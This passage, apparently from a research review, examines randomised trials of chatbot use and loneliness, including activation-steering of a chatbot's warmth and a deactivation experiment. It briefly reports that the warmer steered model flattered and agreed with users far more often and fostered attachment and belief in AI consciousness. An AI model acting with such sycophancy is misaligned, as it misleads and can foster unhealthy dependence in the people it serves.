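The direction of such a link can't be trusted much, as a study of a different chatbot shows. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) followed people who used a companion chatbot for a week, and those who sent more messages had larger falls in loneliness (b = 0.08, p = .046). Taken at face value, this result means that more use relieves loneliness, the opposite of what the ChatGPT trial would suggest.

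Participants in both studies set their own dose, so the two results together don't establish a reversal over length of exposure, in which heavy use helps in the first week and hurts by the fourth. People who find a chatbot comforting have a reason to keep writing to it, so in the companion study the relief may have led them to send more messages. In the ChatGPT trial, people may have kept talking because they felt worse. Either link could arise even if the amount of use had no effect. The studies also differ in the product, the measure of use and the length. The companion result is statistically fragile, since about one study in 22 would find a link at least that strong even if none existed.

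Whether practical advice based on such links is sound depends on which way the causation runs. Fang and colleagues suggest studying chatbots that become more emotionally distant the more a person uses them, and that encourage the person to spend time with other people. This might help if long conversations cause loneliness. But if lonely people seek out long conversations, the chatbot would become more distant when they were doing worst. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to assign the amount of use, as some trials have begun to do.

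### The parallel study of ChatGPT's own users

While the trial ran at the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI studied people who were already using ChatGPT. It ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions, without staff reading them, and combined the results with user surveys. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the survey reached 4,076 people and asked, among other things, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend.

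Emotional conversations were rare overall, but a few heavy voice users had a large share of them, and these users were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI notes that what happens to so small a group "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends", as with the invented company whose average effect was zero.

This study includes the kind of user that the trial almost entirely missed. But OpenAI defined heavy users loosely, counting anyone who was among the 1,000 people sending the most voice mode messages on any single day of the study. The group therefore mixes people who had one unusually talkative day with people who talk for hours every evening. OpenAI also classified people by their use during the study, when their mood may already have been affecting how much they talked.

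Phang and colleagues, who report both studies together, found that very high use went with more self-reported dependence both among the platform's users and in the trial. This suggests that the link isn't limited to paid participants doing a daily task. But it adds little evidence that heavy use causes dependence. People in both studies chose how much to use ChatGPT, and those who feel they need a chatbot will tend to use it more, so both results could be biased in the same way.

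### What the trial does establish

The trial's firmest result is that people chatted longer by voice than by text, by 28% with the neutral voice and 42% with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues can attribute the difference in minutes to the mode because they assigned it at random. Some of the gap may come from the rule for estimating time, which probably undercounts typing more than speech. Still, a feature that raises use by anything close to this much matters to a company worried about heavy use, whatever its other effects.

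The trial also limits how large the average effect of voice could be at a dose of about five minutes a day. With about 327 people in each mode and the larger standard errors, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.09 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. It would probably have detected a substantially larger effect, but it could easily have missed one the size Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants (0.10 standard deviations). The lack of significant effects therefore doesn't show that voice had no effect. OpenAI stresses that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. That is a fair reading for this dose over four weeks, and it is evidence against the fear that a warmer voice quickly makes people dependent.

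The researchers warn against generalising the results further. Four weeks may be too short to detect slow changes, and participants could use only one mode, whereas ordinary users switch between voice and text. All participants lived in the United States, chatted in English and used ChatGPT with OpenAI's safeguards in place. OpenAI also advises against generalising from either study.

The first version does contain a fairer test of whether voice affects some people differently from others. The researchers sorted participants by traits measured before the chatting began instead of by minutes of use. They found no significant sign that voice worked differently for people who started out lonelier or with less social contact, even with standard errors that were probably too small. The engaging voice was associated with lower dependence among people who were more dependent at first, but the researchers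 first measured dependence after a week of chatting, when the mode could already have changed it.

They could have grouped people by earlier ChatGPT use in the same way. Before the trial, 219 participants used ChatGPT by text at least daily. Comparing voice with text separately among these participants and among everyone else would have preserved the randomisation, because the trial could not have affected earlier use. But with only about 73 frequent users in each mode, the comparison could have reliably detected only differences in loneliness of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. A trial designed to find a reversal would have to deliberately recruit far more heavy users.

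## Randomising how strong a feature is: the relationship-seeking trial

Participants in the ChatGPT voice trial chose how long to chat but not how the chatbot behaved. Researchers can therefore randomise the strength of a trait much more easily than they can randomise how long people chat. They give different people the same chatbot with more or less of the trait, as a drug trial gives different patients 10, 20 or 50 milligrams.

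Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomised the strength of a chatbot trait they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, shows interest in the user as a person and shares more about "itself" over the weeks.

### How a steering vector sets the dose

The usual way to make a chatbot warmer is to instruct it in words, as the researchers in the voice trial did. The strength of an instruction is hard to measure, because nobody knows whether "be very warm" is twice as strong as "be warm". Users can also override the instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

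Kirk and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each recalculate it. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it at one layer changes what all the later layers compute, and so changes the reply:

new activations = old activations + λ × v,

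where v is the steering vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers had three language models write about 5,500 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that outsiders can download and alter.

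The trial tested five levels of relationship-seeking, λ = −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same on relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.27.

In an initial calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant trend. The model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics also changed little between λ = −1 and λ = +1. So if people like the strongest version less, it is probably not because it is less coherent.

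The steered model's style was also hard for users to change. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, chatbots that had been given written instructions dropped by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. Those figures are for λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the trial, so users may have had more influence at ±0.5. The unsteered model changed as easily as the instructed ones. People assigned to λ = 0 could therefore partly control how relationship-seeking their chatbot was. The main comparisons exclude this group and are between the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) and the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

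Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) later found support for the method in *Psychological steering of large language models*. Adding a direction to the activations worked better than written instructions in 11 of 14 models and gave approximately linear control. However, the standard personality traits did not move together under steering as a common model of human personality would predict.

The relationship-seeking vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. People who got a warmer chatbot also got a more agreeable one, so the results can't separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness. A company could not use these curves to predict the effects of a warm chatbot that still contradicts its users.

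### Who talked to which version

The main trial enrolled 2,026 adults who were representative of the UK census, and 89% of them completed it. They had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised three things:

- the dose, at five levels
- the topic, which was either emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates
- memory, meaning whether the model could see the person's earlier conversations.

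They assigned people to every combination of these factors, which made 20 groups of about 100. The comparisons for each factor use much larger groups, because they pool people across the other factors. Everyone who discussed politics counts towards the comparison of topics, whatever their dose, and each dose had about 405 people.

Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation at the start of the month and answered the final questionnaire at the end. The researchers also randomised which version of the chatbot these people used, but not which study people joined. Warm and cold versions can therefore be compared as randomised groups within each study, but the comparison between one conversation and a month of them is not randomised.

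Most people whose chatbot had memory noticed it, but it had no effect on their mental health or on how appealing they found the chatbot.

### Appeal and attachment peak at a moderate dose

People rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every week. The table shows the average gap between the warm and cold versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) | Where the curve is highest |
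|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | Moderate warmth |
| Engaging | +5.4 | Moderate warmth |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear difference |
| Sad that the conversations end | +6.0 | Moderate warmth |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Moderate warmth |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Moderate warmth |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Moderate warmth |
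| Believing that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Greatest warmth |

To describe the shape of each curve, the researchers fitted a polynomial,

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³,

along with terms for topic, memory and time. For likeability and engagingness, the linear coefficient b₁ was positive, and the quadratic and cubic coefficients b₂ and b₃ were negative. Invented coefficients with the same signs show what this means.

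| λ | Linear term, 10λ | Quadratic term, −4λ² | Cubic term, −8λ³ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −4 | +8 | −6 |
| −0.5 | −5 | −1 | +1 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| +1 | +10 | −4 | −8 | −2 |

With the linear term alone, each increase in warmth would add the same amount of appeal. The quadratic term lowers both ends of the curve equally. The cubic term has little effect near the middle, but it lowers the warm end and raises the cold end. Together, the three terms produce a curve that is nearly flat among the cold versions, rises through the middle and starts to fall somewhere before +1.

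With a curve like this, the result of a trial with only two versions would depend on which two it compared. In the invented example, going from −1 to +1 gives a gain of 4 points and going from 0 to +1 gives a loss of 2, and neither comparison includes the best version.

Kirk and colleagues put the real peak at λ = 0.5, but they cannot place it precisely because the doses they tested were half a unit apart. The curve between those doses depends on the polynomial. The comparison they preregistered was warm against cold, and they chose the cubic curve by checking how well simpler curves fitted. The same bend appears in several outcomes, which makes it more believable, although all the outcomes were measured in the same people.

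The paper compares people's dislike of the strongest version to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put people off once they exceed what people expect from software. Although people liked the strongest version less, it still affected them, because the belief that AI really is conscious rose in a straight line with the dose.

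If a company worried about attachment capped warmth at a moderate level, it would rule out the strongest version, which people found off-putting, but keep the one they grew most attached to.

The downturn also does not by itself show a sign reversal, which would require the strongest version to do worse than a stated alternative, such as the unsteered model, and not just worse than the moderate version. Attachment is not clearly a benefit or a harm, so a peak in it does not show where a chatbot stops being good for people.

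The trial also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once for the same pay. About 44% stayed to say goodbye, most often to a moderately warm version. On average, the goodbye rate did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, because people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest one. They may have been curious how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

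### What changed over the month

The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth session. Only about half of this fall was habituation, with people tiring of the warm versions and rating them 0.17 points lower each session. The rest came from people growing to appreciate the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

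The warm versions stayed ahead during the observed month. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions and the cold versions would then be ahead. That would be a reversal over length of exposure, though only in how engaging people find the chatbot. This extrapolation may not hold, because habituation often levels off.

The change matters to a company that chooses between versions by asking people after a single conversation, which is also how developers collect much of the feedback they use to train models. Such a company would expect the warm versions to have an 11-point advantage, but it would shrink to 4 points within a month. The company would not make this mistake with ratings of helpfulness, where the warm versions had no advantage at the start or later.

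Emotional conversations followed a similar pattern. At first, people found the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging when they discussed emotional topics than when they discussed politics, but the difference was not significant when averaged over the month. They also found it 4.3 points less helpful in emotional conversations.

By contrast, attachment increased. Separation distress, which the researchers measured as sadness each week when the conversations ended, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose slightly faster with the warm versions, and the difference in trend added up to just under 3 points on the 100-point scale from the first week to the last. People's reliance on the chatbot also grew more when they discussed emotional topics than when they discussed politics.

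Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, which leaves some doubt about its cause. Participants may have been sad that their access was ending, rather than growing more attached with every week of use. If so, there might have been no jump in week four if the study had continued. Staggering the end dates would help to separate the two explanations, because some participants would be about to lose the chatbot in week four while others still had a month left.

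Participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot over the same weeks, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. This weakens the comparison with an ordinary friendship, where excitement also fades but people usually come to feel better understood as they get to know each other.

### Liking, wanting and the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends using the distinction between liking and wanting, which normally go together but can diverge in addiction. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress.

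They then estimated a trend in each for every participant and sorted people by whether the trends pointed up or down.

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking falls | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the bottom-left group, whose liking fell while their wanting rose, the dependency profile. The figure of 23.4% sounds alarming, but some people would land in that cell even if the two trends had nothing to do with each other. Liking fell for 42.5% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the trends were unrelated, the share with both would be

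0.425 × 0.682 = 0.29,

or 29%. The actual share is lower, because people who liked the chatbot more over time also tended to want it more. The sorting also ignores size, so a person whose liking slipped by one point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot and still could not bear to lose it.

The comparison between randomised groups is more informative than the overall share. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

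number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed).

| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Extra people with the profile, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm versions instead of cold | 20 | 5 |
| Emotional topics instead of political | 28 | 3.6 |
| Warm and emotional instead of cold and political | 12 | 8.3 |

The last row is the closest to real companion use. All three results come from one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, the p-value for topic alone would double from 0.037 to 0.074 and that result would no longer be significant, but the other two would still be significant.

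The profile behind the number needed to harm describes a change over four weeks, not a level. Ratings of the warm versions began high and fell, while ratings of the cold ones began low and rose, so more people with a warm version were bound to show falling liking. The number needed to harm therefore partly restates the habituation result. "Harm" is also a strong word here, because on average people with a warm version still found their chatbot more engaging at the end than people with a cold one did.

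The word "dependency" should also be used carefully. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 earlier studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that none of that evidence amounts to attachment, as psychologists define it, or to a behavioural addiction. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean wanting to be near someone, turning to them in distress, drawing on them for the confidence to explore, and being upset at separation. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it displace other activities, or continuing despite real harm.

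The relationship-seeking trial measured distress at separation directly and some other signs of addiction less directly, for instance by asking whether, between sessions, people wanted to talk to the chatbot about problems. But the researchers set the schedule for these conversations, so participants could not lose control of their use and the trial could not have detected addiction. Kirk and colleagues present the pattern as an early signal and call for research on clinical markers of dependence.

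The wish for more AI companionship looks like an effect of repeated contact. People who used a warm version for a month ended up 5.8 points keener on seeking companionship from AI than people who used a cold one. After a single conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. This difference is easier to trust than most comparisons between the two studies, because each study randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions.

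### Well-being did not follow the curve

If a moderate dose of warmth helped people and a high dose hurt them, the difference should appear in their mental health. The researchers combined four questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection).

| Effect after a month, in standard deviations | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
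|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of cold, emotional health | −0.02 | −0.10 to +0.06 |
| Warm instead of cold, social health | +0.05 | −0.04 to +0.13 |
| Emotional topics instead of political, emotional health | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.02 |

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The intervals make a large average effect unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect as big as 0.10, which is how much loneliness fell when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants.

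These are averages over two warm doses, so a benefit at λ = +0.5 and a harm at λ = +1 could cancel out. Kirk and colleagues also compared +0.5 with −0.5 and +1 with −1, and report that their findings held. But each of those comparisons rests mainly on half as many people, which would widen the margin of error from about 0.08 to about 0.11. The trial gives no evidence that the effect on well-being reverses between moderate and strong warmth, but it was probably too imprecise to detect a small reversal.

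People who spent the month on emotional conversations ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The researchers compared both groups with people in the single-exposure study, who had only one conversation. Relative to them, people who discussed politics for a month gained 0.16 standard deviations in emotional health, and people who discussed emotional matters did not change. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations failed to help people but did not directly harm them.

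That interpretation is less secure than the randomised result, for two reasons. First, the two comparisons with the single-exposure study differ by 0.17, but the randomised gap between topics is only 0.09. Most of the remainder must come from the single-exposure study, where people who had one political conversation apparently finished the month about 0.08 below people who had one emotional conversation. That difference is probably due to chance, since one short chat is unlikely to matter a month later. When both single-exposure groups are combined for the comparison, the gain from political conversations shrinks to roughly 0.12.

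The second reason is that taking part in a month-long study may itself be good for people. Participants had a daily task, a small income and regular contact with a research project. If this alone produced a benefit of 0.10, political conversations would have added little, while emotional conversations would have cancelled the benefit and would therefore have been harmful. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third randomised group with the same routine and pay but a different activity, such as reading the news.

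Mood ratings after each session favoured the warm versions more than the monthly questionnaires did. On a 100-point scale, people felt 2.9 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, although this benefit also shrank over the month.

### What ten minutes a day could not show

This trial avoided the main weakness of the voice trial by fixing the length of the conversations. Warm chatbots had little chance to change how long people talked, so differences in who chose to stay longer do not distort the comparison between warm and cold chatbots.

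The trial's design also could not produce heavy use, which is the most likely route to harm. Warmth may make people talk for longer, as voice did, and long conversations may displace time with friends. The trial's 21 sessions add up to at most three and a half hours over a month, not counting some weekly discussion tasks. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day passes that total on the second day. Kirk and colleagues also think that harm may arise when heavy use crowds out healthier activities.

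The fixed wage also matters because it gave people a reason to come back to a chatbot that had begun to bore them. This helped keep bored participants in the data, which is useful for measuring habituation. Among ordinary users, some of the people whose liking fell would presumably have stopped, and those who stayed might have been the ones who wanted the chatbot most. The researchers say it is unclear whether unpaid users would keep using the colder versions, which participants slowly came to like.

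Llama-3.1-70B was also much smaller than the leading models of its time. A more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer, or might be convincing at a level of warmth that seemed false coming from Llama. In either case, the peak could be at a different dose.

Before the trial began, the researchers asked participants how much they used AI. Heavy users ended up 11 points more distressed at separation and 20 points keener on future AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. But this comparison groups people by their earlier AI use, regardless of which chatbot they got, so it doesn't show whether warmth affects heavy users differently.

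The researchers came close to testing that. They compared participants who had a warm chatbot and emotional topics with all the others, and tested whether this combination affected some groups, such as heavy users, differently. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. This is evidence against a very large difference, but the tests could have missed a moderate one, because only about a fifth of participants had the combination and the correction for so many tests is severe.

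A direct test for a reversal would randomise both the chatbot's warmth and how long people use it each day. Four groups would talk to either a moderately warm or a cold version, for either 10 or 60 minutes a day. The effect would reverse if, compared with the cold version, the warm one improved well-being at 10 minutes and worsened it at 60. The harder part would be getting people to talk for the assigned time.

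## Randomising how much people use a chatbot

Getting people to talk to a chatbot for an assigned time is harder than setting how warm it is. Researchers can set the strength of a steering vector exactly, but they can influence use only by asking, paying or reminding participants, or by blocking their access. The available designs differ in how tightly they control use and in how much of the dose-response curve they cover.

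| Design | What researchers randomise | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or another activity | Whether people take up a daily chat | Effect of one small dose, compared with that activity | Doses are low |
| Deactivation experiment | Whether existing users stop for a time | Effect of going from one's usual amount to none | Usual amounts differ between people |
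| Several assigned amounts | Minutes per day | Average outcome at each amount | People drift from their amount, and high amounts may harm them |
| Cap | An upper limit on use | Effect of cutting use down to the limit | Users can switch to another app |
| Encouragement design | A nudge to use more or less | A weighted average of effects on people who respond | Benefits and harms can cancel |

### Giving people a chatbot or something else to do

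In the simplest design, some participants chat every day and others do something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults either to text with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session and earned a bonus of up to $10 a week for regular use. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week, so people will keep to a daily minimum if researchers check and pay them.

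During the three weeks, the groups never differed significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on 18 questions about belonging and relationships. But only 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and could easily miss one several times smaller.

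The comparison group played word games, so both groups gave up ten minutes a day. Any harm from losing that time would be about the same in both and would cancel out. The trial tested whether ten minutes with Replika affects people differently from another solitary ten minutes on a screen. It could not test whether the time spent on Replika displaces human contact.

The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on asking people whether a chatbot helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to report that it had improved their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but their social health scores were no better than other participants'.

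Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with two alternatives in the student trial that found a benefit for mood but not for loneliness. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to message a chatbot called Sam, text an unfamiliar fellow student, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

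Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain the result. Li suggests, according to UBC News, that students also needed a chance to care for someone else. There are simpler explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student may become a friend or pass on an invitation, whatever the messages contain.

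This trial also covers only low amounts of use. Students had to send one meaningful message a day, and they exchanged about eight to ten. Most were not very lonely at the start, which left limited room for improvement.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, did find a benefit at a low dose. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to get an app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks about users' feelings and suggests exercises, some of which involve other people, such as paying someone a compliment. Over six weeks, loneliness fell faster among students with the app, and by the end their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. The students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so the exercises may have mattered more than the chatting.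 Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

Students could use Flourish as much as they liked, but the main text doesn't report results by amount of use. Cachia and colleagues compared everyone offered the app with everyone on the waiting list, which preserves the randomisation but gives only one average effect. They collected no usage data from the app itself and instead asked students to copy their number of active days from its activity log. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days a week, but its averages for the three fortnights add up to 15.9 days in six weeks, or about 2.6 a week. Even with perfect records, comparing frequent with occasional users would be biased because students chose how much to use the app.

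### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that introduce a chatbot rarely produce heavy use, because few people will start using one for an hour a day for a study. A deactivation experiment instead starts with people who already have the habit. Dora Zhao, who led the Stanford experiment on giving up AI assistants, gives a similar reason for the design in an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026). Many experiments had tested what happens when people start using AI, but assistants had since become common and her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

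Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two-week or the one-day break, balancing the groups on daily use and account age. They gave the control group a one-day break instead of none to make the purpose of the study harder to guess and to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

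A browser extension enforced the break by blocking 36 AI sites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers asked people about that.

| Outcome | Two weeks off compared with one day off, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
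| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Emotional state two weeks after the break | +0.08 | 0.294 |

Participants' emotional state did not change detectably during the break either. They did not seem to work less to make time for the extra contact. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, so a trial lasting a few days might not have detected it.

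When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. 19% of answers described seeking out more interaction, and 8% mentioned asking other people for help they would have sought from AI. In an exploratory analysis, more socialising after one week, and more satisfaction with it, were associated with lower loneliness at the end. This fits the idea that AI use displaces contact with other people, but the researchers randomised only the break, so people who socialised more may have become less lonely for other reasons.

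The estimated reduction in loneliness is larger at the follow-up than for the break itself, but the two estimates are compatible with a constant effect. The p-values imply overlapping 95% confidence intervals of about −0.19 to −0.01 for the break and −0.30 to −0.03 for the follow-up. The researchers also used different statistical models for the two estimates.

Participants in such a study know whether they have given up AI, and those who expect a break to do them good may report that it did. The groups were also paid different amounts. People who completed the two-week break earned $80, while those who completed the one-day break earned $5.71.

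The payments probably affected who stayed. In the two-week group, 14% dropped out before the final survey of the break, compared with 26% in the one-day control group, who stood to lose less money. If the control group had also lost only 14%, about one in seven of its finishers would have been people who in fact dropped out. For dropout alone to explain the difference of 0.10, loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more in these missing people than in those who stayed. That is unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.

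Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group stayed off AI throughout. If a partial break had no effect, a complete one would have reduced loneliness by about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 standard deviations. Partial breaks may well have had some effect, in which case the figure is between 0.10 and 0.12.

The finding is therefore credible but modest. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30, and they departed from their preregistered main analysis, though the planned method gave similar results. Repeating the experiment would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

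### What the result for minutes leaves open

In the Stanford experiment, the drop in loneliness from stopping did not detectably vary with daily minutes of use (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.965), but it was larger among people with older accounts (−0.109, p = 0.021).

The coefficient for minutes is almost exactly zero, but its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. If the coefficient is for one standard deviation of daily minutes, then given these data, stopping could reduce loneliness by anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 in someone that far above the average.

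The minutes were also self-reported. If they are as inaccurate as self-reports of other digital media use, a true coefficient of −0.10 would appear as about −0.04. This study would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

The 15-minute minimum is a more basic limitation, because if chatbots help people for the first ten minutes a day and then start to displace other contact, every participant was already past the turning point. The coefficient also measures only a linear trend, so it could be near zero even if stopping affected moderate users more than lighter or heavier users.

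This evidence is also too weak to conclude that length of exposure matters and amount of use doesn't. The two coefficients differ by 0.11, but if their errors are independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. People who opened accounts early may also differ from later users in their jobs, interests or social lives. Only a trial that assigns people different amounts of use can settle how much the amount matters.

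### Why two groups cannot show a bend

A trial with two groups gives the difference in height between two points on a curve, which is compatible with any shape in between. Suppose that the effect of a minutes a day on well-being, compared with no chatbot, is

0.01a − 0.00025a²

standard deviations, in the same way for everyone.

| Minutes a day | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being compared with no chatbot | 0 | +0.04 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |

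Three teams could each compare no chatbot use with a single amount of use. The team that chose 20 minutes would report a benefit, the one that chose 40 no effect, and the one that chose 60 harm. All three would be right, though their results would seem to contradict one another.

Existing trials can't be combined into a reliable curve of benefit against use, because they differ in more than minutes. Flourish reduced loneliness with a few minutes of use a week, while ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day became less lonely when they stopped. But Flourish is a well-being app that sends people off to do exercises, and ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use mostly for productivity. The trials also had different participants and comparison conditions. Any of these differences could explain why the results suggest a benefit at low use and a harm at higher use, even if minutes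 had no effect.

In a deactivation experiment, even the upper point covers a range of amounts, because people differ in how much they usually use the chatbot. The average effect of stopping combines the effects on people who give up 15 minutes a day and people who give up three hours.

### Assigning four amounts

Researchers can test directly for a bend in the relationship between use and its effects by assigning people to at least three amounts of use. *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2023) did this with phones. For a week, 200 people in Germany gave up their smartphones, 226 cut their daily use by an hour, and 193 carried on as usual. Life satisfaction rose and depressive symptoms fell in both the group that gave up phones and the group that cut down. Most effects were stronger, and lasted better over four months, in the group that cut down. Comparing only abstinence with normal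 use would have shown that giving up phones helped, but not that cutting down generally helped more.

That result can't be carried over to chatbots, because people also use phones to reach their friends. Cutting use by an hour also leaves people with different amounts of use, such as 30 minutes for one person and five hours for another. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a review of social media trials, describes mixed results for both abstinence and partial reduction.

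A chatbot trial could assign people to 0, 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day for, say, eight weeks. Researchers could answer a different question by comparing each pair of groups. The last column uses the invented curve.

| Comparison | Question | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes with 0 | Does a little use help? | +0.04 |
| 20 with 0 | Does moderate use help? | +0.10 |
| 20 with 5 | Is moderate use better than a little? | +0.06 |
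| 60 with 20 | Is heavy use worse than moderate use? | −0.40 |
| 60 with 0 | Is heavy use worse than no use? | −0.30 |

To show that the effect reverses, researchers need to find a benefit at 5 or 20 minutes and a harm at 60, both compared with zero minutes. Finding a worse result at 60 minutes than at 20 is not enough, because 60 could still be better than zero.

The group with no chatbot should be free to spend its time as it likes, so that the comparison includes whatever the chatbot displaces. Researchers who also want to know whether the harm comes from the conversations or from the hour they take up could add a fifth group with 60 minutes of word games. But every extra group costs money or makes the others smaller. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* lists a 2019 trial that assigned people to one, two, three or four weeks without social media, with only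 17 to 28 people in each group, too few to show any but very large differences.

#### People who don't keep to their amount

Some people will not keep to their assigned amount. Suppose half of the 60-minute group chat for the full hour and the other half stop after ten minutes. On the invented curve, the first half lose 0.30 and the second half gain about 0.08, so the group's average is −0.11. That average correctly estimates the effect of being told to chat for an hour, but it understates the harm of actually chatting for an hour by almost two thirds.

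Plotting the group at its actual average of 35 minutes would make the problem worse. The true effect at 35 minutes is +0.04, so the chart would show harm at an amount that is slightly beneficial. Moving each person to the group that matches their actual minutes is no better, because people would then be grouped by how much they chose to use the chatbot rather than by the amount they were assigned.

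The best protection is to make the assigned amount easy to follow. A chatbot built for the study can count the minutes and close when the day's time is up, which prevents the 5-minute group from drifting towards 20. A minimum is harder to enforce. Most participants in the ChatGPT voice trial did little more than their required five minutes a day. The bonuses and screenshots in the Replika trial got people to use the chatbot for ten minutes, but nobody has shown that these methods would get people to use it for an hour.

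#### People who leave

Dropout is likely to rise with the dose, because an hour a day is a burden and the people it upsets have a reason to leave. If the true average in the 60-minute group is −0.30, and the worst-affected 30%, who lose 0.70 on average, all leave, the average among those who remain is only −0.13.

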